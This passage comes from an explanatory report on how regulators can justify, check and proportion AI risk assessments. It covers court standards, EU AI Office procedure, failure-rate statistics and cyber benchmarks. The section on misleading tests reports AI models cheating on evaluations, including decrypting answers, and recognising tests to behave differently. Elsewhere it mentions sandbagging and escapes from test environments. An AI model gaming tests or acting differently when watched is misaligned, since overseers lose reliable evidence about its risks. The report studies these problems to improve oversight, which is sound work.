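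The Court struck down the new limit. The leading opinion, which four of the nine justices supported at least in part, held that the agency first had to find that existing exposure posed a "significant risk" and that the new limit would reduce it. A one-in-a-billion chance of dying from a drink of chlorinated water would clearly not be significant, while a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying from regularly inhaling petrol fumes might well be. The agency didn't need scientific certainty, and it could use cautious assumptions that reputable scientists supported. Four dissenting justices objected that this would leave workers unprotected from serious dangers that nobody could yet measure.

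The same objection applies to the least understood AI risks. However, the Court was interpreting one workplace safety law, and a legislature could set a different standard for AI.

In *State Farm* (1983), the US Supreme Court ruled that an agency has to show a "rational connection between the facts found and the choice made", and can't justify its decision just by pointing to "substantial uncertainty". The US road safety agency had required new cars to have airbags or automatic seat belts, but dropped the rule in 1981. Carmakers were planning to install mostly automatic belts that people could detach, so the agency doubted that the rule would save many lives. The Court held that the agency should at least have considered requiring airbags.

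The decision matters for AI because it applies to loosening a rule as well as tightening one. If a regulator abolished a mandatory test because every AI model could now pass it, the regulator would have to explain why it had not replaced the test with a harder one.

### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

Two US courts reached different results in 2026 over the government's claim that Anthropic was a supply-chain risk. The company's terms prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the Department of War demanded a contract allowing "all lawful uses" and that Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March, Secretary Pete Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems posed a significant risk.

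The government relied on two laws, and Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court. A federal court in California provisionally blocked one designation in March. The court called the government's record "slim" in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the court found this designation to be unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech.

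The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, considered the other designation, which was based on a 2018 procurement security law. In April it refused to suspend the designation. In reasoning quoted by MeriTalk, the court weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage military procurement during a conflict. On 25 September it ruled for the government by two votes to one. The majority found "ample support" for the conclusion that Claude presented a national-security risk covered by the law, and accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk.

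Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argues that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of bad motive, and that it conflicts with the California decision. It also says the Secretary skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. The department ordered Anthropic's products removed on 6 March, but Anthropic (2026) said in its brief that it received the formal determination only on 19 March. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the full court to take the case.

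Both cases concern what the government may buy, and neither court had to decide how dangerous Claude is to the public. A safety regulator shouldn't expect the deference that judges give to military procurement. It can learn more from the California case, where the earlier dispute became part of the evidence against the designation. A regulator that has recently quarrelled with a company should be able to show that it would have reached the same finding about a competitor with the same test results.

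### From a question to a withdrawal

A regulator needs stronger evidence for actions with more serious consequences for the company. The table shows how this works for general-purpose AI models in the EU, using the hospital example. It draws on the AI Act and the procedural rules in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*.

| Action | What the AI Office has to show | Evidence that might be enough |
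|---|---|---|
| Request for information | The answers would help it check compliance | Another body's report that the model can break into networks |
| Evaluation of the model | Its information is insufficient, or there is a possible systemic risk to investigate | A provider's reply with no data on how well its safeguards work |
| Urgent interim measure | A risk of serious damage, and an apparent breach of the Act | Current attacks using the model, and no risk assessment for them |
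| Request for mitigation | A serious and substantiated concern based on its own evaluation | Tests of the public version, and a comparison with open models |
| Fine | An intentional or negligent breach | Internal documents showing that the provider knew about a gap and ignored it |
| Withdrawal | A withdrawal is necessary and appropriate | The evidence for mitigation, plus reasons why stricter safeguards would fail |

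The AI Office doesn't have to follow the rows in order, because they require proof of different things. For example, it can fine a provider for withholding a document without showing that the AI model is dangerous, and it can seek the withdrawal of a dangerous model without showing that the provider was careless. In competition cases involving fines, EU courts give the company the benefit of any remaining doubt, and they would probably do the same for fines under the AI Act.

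The Act requires a "serious and substantiated concern" for mitigation but, oddly, doesn't repeat this test for withdrawal. The AI Office would still be unwise to withdraw a model on weaker evidence, because a court that applied *Tetra Laval* would ask whether the evidence supported the measure, and withdrawal harms a provider far more than an extra safeguard does.

Interim measures are the fastest way to keep an AI model off the market, but they require both an urgent danger and signs that the provider broke the rules. If a model were dangerous but its provider had apparently complied with the Act, the AI Office would have to use its other powers. A provider might also challenge the interim power. The Commission based the regulation on articles of the Act that let it set detailed arrangements for evaluations and fines, and a court might decide that blocking a model goes beyond those arrangements.

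So far, the AI Office has mostly asked questions. It sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers began (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Providers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about their duties under Article 55. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) reports that most questions concerned safety and copyright.

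According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission later asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about their safety incidents, namely how many there had been, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their risk assessments. Several civil society groups have urged EU leaders to ensure evaluations, fines and removal from the market where necessary. The companies' answers will help determine whether such steps can be justified. For example, if a provider has no record of who could stop a test, the AI Office has a specific reason to look more closely.

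The AI Office has slightly different tools for the AI systems it supervises, such as a chatbot that a company builds on its own model. The Omnibus, as published on EUR-Lex, lets it ask for information through either a simple request, which the company may decline to answer, or a binding decision, which the company can challenge in court. Either way, the Office must state its purpose, and misleading answers can lead to a fine. If national law requires a judge's permission for an inspection, the judge can ask why the Office suspects a breach and how serious it would be. The judge can't demand the case file or decide whether the inspection is necessary, because only the Court of Justice can review whether the Office's decision is lawful.

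### How an AI Office case proceeds

The procedural rules for general-purpose models entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). When the AI Office demands access to a model, its decision must specify the technical means, the conditions and the deadline. The access must suit the evaluation's purpose, but it can be as extensive as the access the provider's own employees have, and can include the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour.

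The AI Office can appoint outside experts to do the evaluation. It must consider whether they have had contracts with any provider in at least the previous 12 months, and the provider can object to an appointment. These rules deal mainly with independence and confidentiality. After the *Technische Universität München* judgment, the AI Office should also record why each expert is qualified to judge the particular risk.

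Before imposing a fine, the AI Office sends the provider its preliminary findings. The provider has at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages plus supporting evidence. It can ask for more time, but the AI Office may ignore anything that arrives late.

The provider also gets access to the case file at this stage. It receives every document that the findings mention, with other people's business secrets blacked out. Its outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can normally see the rest of the file without redactions, on condition that they don't share it with the provider. This arrangement could let a regulator keep its test questions secret, so that companies can't train their models on them, while still letting the provider's outside experts check whether the questions were fair.

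A provider cannot see the internal papers of the AI Office or its scientific panel, although the AI Office may disclose whatever it needs to prove a breach. If a finding depends on the panel's reasoning, the AI Office should include that reasoning in the findings so that the provider can respond to it.

The 21-day minimum and the access to the file apply to fines, but the regulation sets no similar timetable for a request to withdraw a model. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights still gives everyone the right to be heard before an authority takes an individual measure that would harm them. The AI Office would therefore be safer offering a similar chance to reply, with less time if the danger is urgent.

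The AI Office can impose a fine up to five years after the conduct ended. Steps such as a request for information restart the five-year period, but the total normally can't exceed ten years. If a breach ended in October 2026 and the AI Office sent a request in October 2028, it would have until October 2033 to impose a fine. By then the AI model would probably have been out of use for years.

The Commission published separate draft rules for AI systems on 12 October 2026. Rijo (2026), in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*, reports that they also restrict access to much of the file to outside advisers, and that the Commission planned to adopt them before the end of the year. The Future of Life Institute (2026), in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings*, broadly supports the draft but asks for more protection for third parties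 who supply information. Without that protection, a competitor or security firm that knows about misuse might not come forward.

### Designing the assessment for a later challenge

These requirements affect how a regulator should do the assessment as well as how it should write it up.

For every step in a risk model, the regulator should record the figure it used, its source, who chose it and which alternatives they rejected. In the hospital example, the share of attackers who would switch to an open model is an assumption, and a judge should be able to find it without reconstructing the calculation. The regulator should also keep evidence against its own conclusion. A file that omits a report favourable to the provider is incomplete under *Tetra Laval*.

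**A regulator should state the uncertainty and show whether it changes the decision.** In the earlier cost comparison, stricter refusals were justified unless more than about 73% of attackers switched. If the evidence suggests that between 30% and 60% would switch, the regulator can admit that it doesn't know the exact share and still defend the measure. If the range is 50% to 90%, it needs better evidence or an explicit argument for acting as a precaution. Reporting only the midpoint of 70% would make the case look stronger than it is, and the provider's experts would probably notice.

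**The regulator's steps should be reproducible.** It should save the exact version of the AI model, the instructions, the tools, the limits on time and computing, and the full record of every run, including failed ones. This matters especially for the AI Office, which can make a provider switch off the logs that would show what its testers did. If it does that without keeping its own complete record, neither the provider nor a court can check the result. For the AI systems it supervises, the Office can also order a company to preserve data and documents, and it should do so early.

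The regulator should let the provider reply while the reply can still change the finding. The provider may know that a test used an outdated safeguard or that an apparent attack came from its own security team. The regulator should send it the risk scenario, the main assumptions and the test results, because a provider that sees only the conclusion can do little more than disagree. In its final decision, the regulator should answer each serious objection and explain what it changed in response. If the provider supplies better data on how often its safeguards fail, the regulator should redo the calculation, even if the new result might no longer support the planned measure.

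## How can a risk estimate be checked when the harm has never happened?

When a harm is a frequent error, such as an urgent call placed in the wrong queue, testers can check the risk estimate by counting how often the error happens. For a catastrophe that has never happened, there is no count to compare with the estimate, so a regulator has to check the parts of the estimate instead.

### Counting failures

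Testers can put an upper limit on a failure rate even if they never see a failure. Suppose a system fails with probability p in each trial, independently of the other trials. The chance that n trials all succeed is (1 − p)^n. By convention, testers rule out any failure rate that would produce n successes in a row less than 5% of the time. The highest rate they can't rule out is the one for which (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so p is about 3/n.

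| Claim about the failure rate | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|
| Under 1% | 300 |
| Under 0.1% | 3,000 |
| Under 1 in a million | 3 million |
| Under 1 in a billion | 3 billion |

If one trial fails, testers need about 470 trials in total to support the 1% claim. The 5% convention also means a system with a true failure rate of 1% will get through 300 trials without a failure about one time in twenty. A provider that ran the whole test twenty times on such a system would have a 64% chance of getting at least one run without failures that it could show the regulator. The regulator should therefore ask for the results of every run.

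*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applied this reasoning to eight sets of safety tests. Seven were large enough to support a claim that a model gives harmful answers less than 1% of the time, but even the largest, with 2,100 prompts, was too small to support a claim of less than 0.1%. A model that gives a harmful answer to one prompt in 1,000 would have a 59% chance of passing all 520 prompts in AdvBench, a widely used set.

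The trials must also be independent, but test prompts often aren't. Testers may write a few templates and vary the wording, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. With 25 prompts per template and a modest correlation of 0.1 between them, 300 prompts carry about as much information as 88 independent ones. The upper limit then rises from 1% to roughly 3.4%. Kaur adds that an expert who sends a hundred messages, each building on the last, has run only one trial.

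Mathematical proof can replace some test runs. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) shows that if engineers can prove a program correct for all but a thousandth of the cases it will handle, they need only a thousandth as many test runs, all drawn from the unproven cases. This can help with the conventional software around an AI model, but such proofs become impractical for neural networks with more than a few thousand neurons.

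### Certifying a system without looking inside

Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose a certificate for systems that engineers can test but not take apart. A public authority first publishes an acceptable failure rate and the range of disturbances the system must withstand. The developer then runs a statistical test. Levy and Perl illustrate it with a car camera that has to recognise pedestrians so that the car brakes in time:

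1. Testers draw random images of pedestrians that the system classifies correctly.
2. They disturb each image many times, for example with glare, lens scratches or sensor noise, and record the system's confidence in its most likely wrong answer.
3. They check whether these values follow a bell curve, if necessary after rescaling them.
4. From the curve, they calculate how often the wrong answer's confidence would cross a fixed threshold.
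5. They average the results over all images, add a margin for sampling error, and compare the total with the acceptable rate.

Testers can estimate the rate of failures too rare to observe by assuming that a model's confidence scores follow a bell curve. Suppose the model's confidence in a wrong answer averages 0.20, with a standard deviation of 0.05, and a failure occurs when it exceeds 0.50. That threshold is six standard deviations above the average, so a bell curve predicts a failure about once in a billion times. But a few thousand samples can't show that the scores still follow the curve so far from the average.

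The braking case has no measured results, and the supporting experiments come from earlier work on the same tools. On aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 neurons, the estimates were within 1% of an exact count and took under 16 minutes instead of hours. For language models given text with typing errors, the bell curve often didn't fit. The estimates were still close (94.44% against a true 94.61% in one case), but the method gives no formal guarantee when the curve doesn't fit.

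These results fall far short of the target in the braking case, which is one failure in a billion hours. An error of 1% is ten million times larger. The margin in step 5 comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which requires about 2.3/t² images for a margin of t at 99% confidence. That is about 23,000 images for a margin of one percentage point and two billion billion for one in a billion. Someone would also have to convert failures per image into failures per hour.

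Levy and Perl exclude deliberate attacks and conditions outside the agreed range from their method, and they acknowledge that random sampling can miss a narrow but dangerous weakness. The method therefore suits narrow products with failure limits of around 1% much better than general-purpose AI models. Its most useful feature is that the regulator has to say publicly what failure rate it accepts before anyone sees a result.

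### Lower and upper bounds

An insurer can compare a flood model with flood records, but no such records exist for an unprecedented catastrophe, and regulators estimate its risk in order to prevent the event that would test the estimate. Even three billion harmless answers from a chatbot would not put an upper limit on the probability of an AI-enabled epidemic, because that probability also depends on attackers, laboratories and public health services.

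*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* draws on a workshop where 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance discussed this problem. Jackson and colleagues report that the participants considered validation one of the least developed parts of the field. They also observed that many current methods in effect give lower bounds on risk, because each scenario that analysts leave out would add to the total, as with the nine cyberattack scenarios. Nobody has an objective test for whether a set of scenarios is complete enough.

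Suppose a regulator's limit for an AI model is €100 million in added losses a year. If the estimated losses from five scenarios add up to €130 million, the regulator has grounds to act, because any missing scenarios can only raise the total. If they add up to €70 million, the model may still be over the limit. The sum is only a lower bound, and the regulator would need an upper bound to show that the model is within the limit. The lower bound holds only if the estimates aren't too high. If experts put each loss at twice its true value, the regulator can't treat €130 million as a lower bound.

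The workshop participants suggested using cautious assumptions and upper-bound estimates to set thresholds, while a lower bound may be enough to choose between safeguards. An upper bound is easiest to find when every route to the harm includes the same step. For example, anyone who misuses an AI model on its provider's servers needs access to an account. If only 200 vetted organisations have accounts, the regulator can put an upper bound on the number of possible attackers without imagining every attack, provided the estimate allows for theft of accounts or of the model itself.

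### Checking parts of the estimate

Sensitivity analysis shows which inputs matter to a risk estimate. In the earlier ransomware example, 1,000 attempts a year, a 2% success rate and €1 million in damage per successful attack gave a yearly loss of €20 million. An analyst can vary one of these inputs at a time and see how much the estimated loss changes.

| Input | Plausible range | Yearly loss |
|---|---|---|
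| Attempts | 500 to 2,000 | €10 million to €40 million |
| Success rate | 0.8% to 4.1% | €8 million to €41 million |
| Damage per attack | €0.9 million to €1.1 million | €18 million to €22 million |

If the limit is €30 million, better data on damage won't settle whether the loss exceeds it, but better data on attempts or success rates might. Varying one input at a time understates the uncertainty. The loss is €90 million with all three inputs at their highest and about €4 million with all three at their lowest. The analysis also leaves out the effect of any input that nobody included.

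Comparing several risk models can expose what each one omits. Weather forecasters combine models and give more weight to those that have predicted well. Analysts of AI catastrophes have no such track record to use, so they can only check whether the models' results agree. Agreement is weak evidence if every model relies on the same benchmark or the same few experts. It is often more useful to find where the models disagree, because that shows analysts which assumption to investigate.

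Researchers can test some individual steps of an attack directly. Suppose experts estimate that AI raises a beginner's chance of gaining administrator rights from 40% to 48%. An uplift trial, which compares people who have AI with people who don't, would need about 600 people in each group to detect a difference that small reliably. With 100 in each, the measured difference could easily be off by 14 percentage points, so the trial could expose a gross error in the estimate but not confirm it. Jackson and colleagues expect such trials to become more important because records of attacks without AI will become harder to find.

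Testers should also check whether their methods work. Kaur recommends trying a test on an AI model known to have the dangerous ability. Suppose a team of attackers succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. If the team fails against a new model, the odds that it is dangerous fall by a factor of nine. If the team instead succeeds against 85% of acceptable models, the same failure lowers the odds by only a third. Few companies publish these success rates, so a regulator will usually have to ask for them.

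Assumptions that were correct at first can go out of date. The workshop participants proposed a register that lists each assumption with its evidence and level of confidence, with a review whenever something relevant changes. For example, a risk model might assume that open models are nine months behind the best closed ones at cyberattacks. That was reasonable for most of 2025, when the AI Security Institute measured a gap of 6 to 10 months. In 2026 it found that leading open models were 4 to 7 months behind.

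Finally, a risk estimate can be checked against smaller precursors of the catastrophe, if there are any. If a risk model predicts about two escapes from test environments a year and companies report six, the model is probably wrong, since six or more would occur in less than 2% of years if it were right. After the incidents of 2026, Anthropic raised its assessment of catastrophic risk from its models' own misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low". Raising it was sensible, but without numbers outsiders can't judge whether the change was large enough. A regulator could ask providers to state in advance which events would change their estimates, and by how much.

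### When the tests themselves mislead

Most of these checks rely on model evaluations, but AI models have become too capable for some tests, such as Cybench, and can cheat on others. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 recognised a test of web research and decrypted the answers. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A regulator therefore needs the record of what the AI model did during a test as well as its score.

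Tests can also differ from real use. Kaur compared two well-known sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user requests and found that the test prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the requests. Kaur could not check whether the test prompts also differ from real attacks, because no large public collection of attacks exists. Even so, a test that finds no failures puts an upper limit on the likely failure rate only for the kind of prompt tested.

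OpenAI's *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* describes one remedy, replaying real conversations with a recent model through the new one after removing identifying details. This gives a more realistic picture of everyday failures, but it can't show how people will use abilities the older model lacked. A regulator would also need the provider's data to repeat the test.

Another problem is that AI models can often tell when someone is testing them. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) asked 12 models to distinguish records of tests from records of real use. Shown one of each, the four open models would rank the test as more test-like about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Anthropic's researchers look for signs of this awareness inside its models. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), they found that it shaped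 a substantive choice in 43% of audit records for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. The company said little about how those choices changed the results.

The effect of being tested varies between AI models. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a quick experiment in one artificial setting that tempted models to cheat. Adding a line that said the setting was part of a benchmark reduced Claude Fable 5.2's rate of shortcuts from 34% to 7% but barely changed its predecessor's. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) reports that all six models studied handled warnings and restrictions worse in tests than in comparable real use, the opposite of what many people fear. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's real purpose improved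 its performance, and telling it a false purpose worsened its performance.

An AI model may behave differently when it recognises a test, so a regulator can't assume that test results always understate or always overstate the risk, and more tests of the same kind won't help. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that deceives people in 5% of tests, below the limit of 10%. If recognising a test lowers the rate by 20 percentage points, the model deceives people 25% of the time in real use.

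If an AI model can recognise tests, this weakens claims that it rarely misbehaves much more than findings that it can do something. A model that broke into Zero Energy has shown that it can do so, whether or not it recognised the test. To check a claim that a model rarely misbehaves, a regulator should ask for results on the same task in an obvious test and in a realistic setting, and for the difference between them. Sometimes the right response is to withhold a conclusion. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested.

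### What a validity argument contains

A regulator needs some way to bring these doubts together, and *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) proposes a written "Validity Case". It must show that the evidence supports a particular claim and the intended use of that claim. Unlike a safety case, it does not have to show that the system is safe.

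The paper's main example is an employer whose AI model predicts which applicants will stay for a year. Managers treat a low score as a sign of poor diligence and reject the applicant. Construct validity concerns whether the score measures diligence, which it may not, since people also leave because of bad working conditions. Internal validity concerns whether something else explains the pattern in the data, such as privileged employees getting better assignments. External validity concerns whether a pattern among past employees also holds for the kinds of applicants the company used to turn away.

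External validity can be poor, meaning that a model's test results can differ greatly from what happens when people use it. Mukundan and colleagues cite a trial in which 1,298 people worked through medical scenarios. The AI models did well on their own, but people who used them identified the relevant conditions less accurately than people who used their usual sources.

The Validity Case consists of seven questions. They were written for decisions about individuals but also suit risk estimates, such as a provider's claim that its AI model adds less than €10 million a year to ransomware losses.

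| Question | What the provider would have to explain |
|---|---|
| What claim will support the decision? | Which version of the model, which victims and which period the €10 million covers |
| Do the observations support that meaning? | Why a test score reflects skill at real break-ins rather than memorised solutions |
| What could undermine the inference? | Missing scenarios, cheating and test recognition |
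| Why does the evidence apply here? | How the test networks and participants compare with real companies and criminals |
| What reliance is justified? | Whether the evidence covers public release or only access for vetted users |
| Who must answer a challenge? | Who is responsible for the estimate and who can correct it |
| When must reliance change? | Which new models, attacks or test results would trigger a review |

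The assessor can reach one of four findings. If the claim has no clear meaning, the provider must rewrite or withdraw it. If the evidence is too weak, the provider must gather more, narrow the claim or stop relying on it. If the evidence supports a limited use, the assessor allows only that use. If the evidence contradicts the claim, the provider must stop relying on it and reconsider earlier decisions. Mukundan and colleagues warn against averaging the answers into one score, because strong evidence on one question could hide a serious gap on another. Nobody has yet tested whether different assessors would reach the same findings.

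### Is an unchecked number better than none?

Critics of numerical estimates can object that parts of an estimate remain unchecked even after all this work. Some workshop participants doubted that detailed risk models were worth building with such poor data, since extra detail can create a false sense of accuracy. People also tend to keep repeating a number after its caveats have been dropped. For example, the Reactor Safety Study's reassuring total reached the public through a summary from which the US nuclear regulator later withdrew its endorsement.

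Supporters reply that a decision without numbers contains the same assumptions, only less visibly. Suppose an attack would cost €10 billion, and a regulator would restrict an AI model if the expected loss reached €100 million a year. If the regulator leaves the model on the market because the risk is "low", it has in effect assumed that the yearly probability of an attack is below 1%, but nobody can challenge that figure because it was never written down. Jackson and colleagues add that building a risk model exposes gaps in the evidence even before anyone fills in the numbers.

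The supporters are right that the assumptions exist either way, but that is a better reason to write them down than to trust the total. A regulator can therefore require a note with every figure on how thoroughly anyone has checked it.

In the ransomware example, the note might say that crime records support the number of attempts, that a trial has tested one of the four steps, and that the other three rest on expert judgement alone. A company disputing the result, or a regulator with money for one more study, would then know to look first at those three steps.

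## How much testing is it proportionate to demand?

A regulator can nearly always think of another test, but each one costs the provider money and takes time. EU law requires demands for testing, like any other measure, to be proportionate. In an article that follows a series of AI Office workshops on this question, Mougan and colleagues work out what the three parts of the proportionality test mean for model evaluations.

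### Suitable, necessary and balanced

A test is suitable if it provides at least a minimum of information about the risk. Mougan and colleagues look for four qualities:

- A realistic test resembles actual conditions, including incomplete information and people who make mistakes.
- A sensitive test produces different scores for models of different ability, so a test that every model passes, or every model fails, has little value.
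- A specific test uses tasks that belong to the risk scenario. A quiz on security theory reveals little about whether an AI model could lock a hospital's records.
- A rigorous test measures what it is meant to measure, and gives similar results when someone repeats it.

These are matters of degree, and the article leaves it to regulators and scientists to decide case by case how much of each is enough.

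A test is necessary if no other test is at least as informative and less burdensome. Part of the burden is intrusion, such as access to a model's weights or an interruption of the provider's service. The rest is resources, including the cost of developing the test and the computing power, time and staff needed to run it.

Finally, a test is balanced if its burden doesn't clearly outweigh the value of the information it provides. Even the least burdensome way to learn something can fail this requirement if the information isn't valuable enough.

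To see how the three parts work together, suppose experts have scored four tests from 0 to 10 for how much each reveals about one risk.

| Test | Cost | Information |
|---|---|---|
| A | €20,000 | 3 |
| B | €100,000 | 5 |
| C | €150,000 | 4 |
| D | €500,000 | 8 |

The regulator can't justify C, because B costs less and reveals more. A, B and D form a Pareto frontier, the set of options that no other option beats on both cost and information. If the regulator needs a score of at least 4, A is unsuitable on its own. The choice between B and D then depends on whether the extra information is worth €400,000.

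In practice, one test may be more realistic and another more rigorous. No single score captures how much information each provides, so someone has to judge which difference matters for the risk in question.

### Three tests for finding software flaws

Mougan and colleagues apply this to their example of an attacker looking for unknown flaws in open-source code, and compare three benchmarks.

HonestCyberEval is the cheapest. Ristea and Mavroudis (2024), in *HonestCyberEval*, used 14 flaws that the organisers of a competition had planted in a copy of the web server Nginx. With the faulty code in front of it, the AI model has up to 15 attempts to write an input that triggers each flaw. The most expensive model cost $327 to test and most cost less than $50. (Mavroudis is also a co-author of the article on proportionality.)

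BountyBench takes much more work to set up. Researchers installed 25 real systems by hand, including their servers and databases, and wrote a working attack for each of 40 flaws. This work lets testers see where an AI model gets stuck. In 2025 the best agent exploited 67.5% of the flaws when given details of them, far more than any agent found without those details.

The largest is *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025), which contains 1,507 past flaws from 188 software projects. In the main task, the AI model gets a description of a flaw and has to write an input that crashes the faulty version of the program but not the repaired one. Wang and colleagues spent more than $40,000 on model access and used 1,000 hours of computing on specialised chips to evaluate eleven models.

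Mougan and colleagues conclude that each benchmark can offer something the others can't provide more cheaply, so all three belong on the frontier. They suggest a regulator might start with HonestCyberEval and require one of the others only if there are signs of higher risk.

They consider CyberGym the most rigorous benchmark because its larger number of tasks gives more reliable statistics. But it covers only memory errors, mostly in C and C++ programs. BountyBench covers 40 flaws, compared with CyberGym's 1,507, but they are more varied and include one that let a customer delete another customer's project. A regulator worried about hospitals' patient portals might learn more from BountyBench.

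A regulator may not need all 1,507 tasks either. If an AI model solves 85% of them, the margin of error is about 2 percentage points. With 100 randomly chosen tasks, the margin would be about 7 points, at a fifteenth of the running cost. If the regulator only wants to know whether the model solves more than half, 100 tasks are enough, and demanding the full set would fail the test of necessity.

### How the tests have aged

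The February 2026 article compares benchmarks that can no longer serve their proposed purposes for the most advanced AI models. OpenAI's o1-preview, a model from 2024, had already solved 13 of HonestCyberEval's 14 tasks, so the benchmark was close to its limit. It can still identify weak models that don't need the next test, but nearly every leading model would score high enough to need it.

The best score on CyberGym was 22% in the original study. By August 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 83.6%, according to *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026). Anthropic has stopped reporting CyberGym results for its newest models "due to saturation".

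CyberGym also has faults that its large number of tasks can't correct. Ding and Wu (2026) checked all 1,507 tasks for *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* and found inconsistent materials in 22.4%. In some, the description pointed to the wrong flaw. In others, the "repaired" program still contained a flaw that fitted the description, so the benchmark could reject a correct answer. One AI model, GLM-5.3, had passed 85.3% of tasks, but the figure fell to 78.8% when Ding and Wu counted only answers that triggered the intended flaw. They relied largely on AI models for these judgements and say that the 78.8% figure needs independent checking. Still, the 6.5-point difference is more than three times the margin of error for 1,507 tasks.

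How much this matters depends on what the regulator wants to know. An AI model that crashes a program through a flaw other than the one the test targets has still found a real flaw, so the lower score doesn't necessarily mean the model is less dangerous.

Newer tests are better at showing differences between the leading models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement compares the model with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, as do Irregular and the AI Security Institute.

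| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (turning known flaws into attacks) | 78.5% | 100% |
| ExploitBench with flaws from June to August 2026 | 5.5% | 39.0% |
| ExploitGym (a larger test of the same skill) | 30.3% | 42.4% |
| FrontierCyber, Hard challenges (real software and hardware) | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, Elite challenges | None solved | None solved |
| Zero Energy | Never solved | Solved in every completed run |

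ExploitBench can't show progress beyond GPT-6 Astra, and the Elite challenges don't yet register any of the progress that led to that model. The version of ExploitBench with recent flaws separates the two models clearly, partly because neither is likely to have seen those flaws in training. It will lose this advantage as the flaws become well known, so testers will have to keep replacing them.

The burden of developing a test depends partly on how many AI models testers can use it on before it saturates. Developing a test for €300,000 works out at €30,000 per model if it lasts for ten models and €150,000 if it lasts for only two. Newer benchmarks also cover more of an attack or its repair. *CyberGym-E2E* (2026), for example, tests both finding flaws and writing repairs.

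A regulator should therefore avoid naming particular benchmarks in a rule that takes years to change. The rule could instead require a test that still separates the leading models, and the regulator could list the tests that currently qualify in a register like the one proposed for state-of-the-art methods. If the rule named a benchmark that later became saturated, a provider would have a good argument that an order to run it is unsuitable, however little the test costs.

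### Screening first

Mougan and colleagues recommend testing in tiers, starting with methods that need few resources, such as multiple-choice questions. Unless an AI model clearly fails these, testers move on to more demanding methods until they have enough confidence in the risk estimate.

Suppose a regulator is assessing ten AI models. A screen costs €20,000 per model and a full study costs €500,000. Studying all ten would cost €5 million. Screening all ten first would cost €200,000. If the screen cleared seven, studying the other three would cost €1.5 million, bringing the total to €1.7 million and saving €3.3 million. But if the screen were saturated and cleared none, the total would rise to €5.2 million.

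The saving depends on the seven cleared models being harmless. Suppose each has a 2% chance of being dangerous despite its result, and a dangerous model would cause €50 million in damage that a full study would have prevented. The expected loss is then 7 × 0.02 × €50 million, or €7 million, so the scheme costs society more than it saves. If the chance is only 0.2% per model, the expected loss falls to €0.7 million and screening is worthwhile.

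The full study can also miss dangerous models. If it would catch only half of them, skipping it causes an expected loss of €3.5 million, about as much as the scheme saves. Even then, providers keep most of the saving while the public bears the loss, so a regulator shouldn't treat equal sums as a fair exchange.

An AI model can also fail a screening test for reasons other than a lack of ability. Ristea and Mavroudis report that o1-preview at first refused some of their tasks but later solved them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet identified the right weakness in one task but never wrote a long enough input to trigger it. A provider that looked only at the scores would have found both kinds of failure reassuring.

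The European Commission's Code of Practice requires providers to run "lighter-touch" evaluations at chosen points in an AI model's development, such as after a certain amount of training, and to look more closely if the results call for it. But these light tests don't have to meet the Code's technical standards, which require testers to bring out a model's full ability and guard against deliberate underperformance. Those safeguards matter most in the light tests, because a model that wrongly appears to lack an ability may not be examined further.

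The Code limits the damage by requiring a full assessment before any model with systemic risk goes on the market, so a provider can't use a light test to skip that assessment. The ten-model scheme would suit cases where the regulator has more freedom, such as deciding which models it will test itself.

A regulator can check its screen by sending one of the seven cleared models, chosen at random, to a full study. This raises the total to €2.2 million, still less than half the cost of studying all ten. One check a year couldn't prove that the screen's miss rate is below 1%, but it might expose a very poor screen, and it would give providers less reason to tune their models to pass the screen.

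### Graded approaches in other sectors

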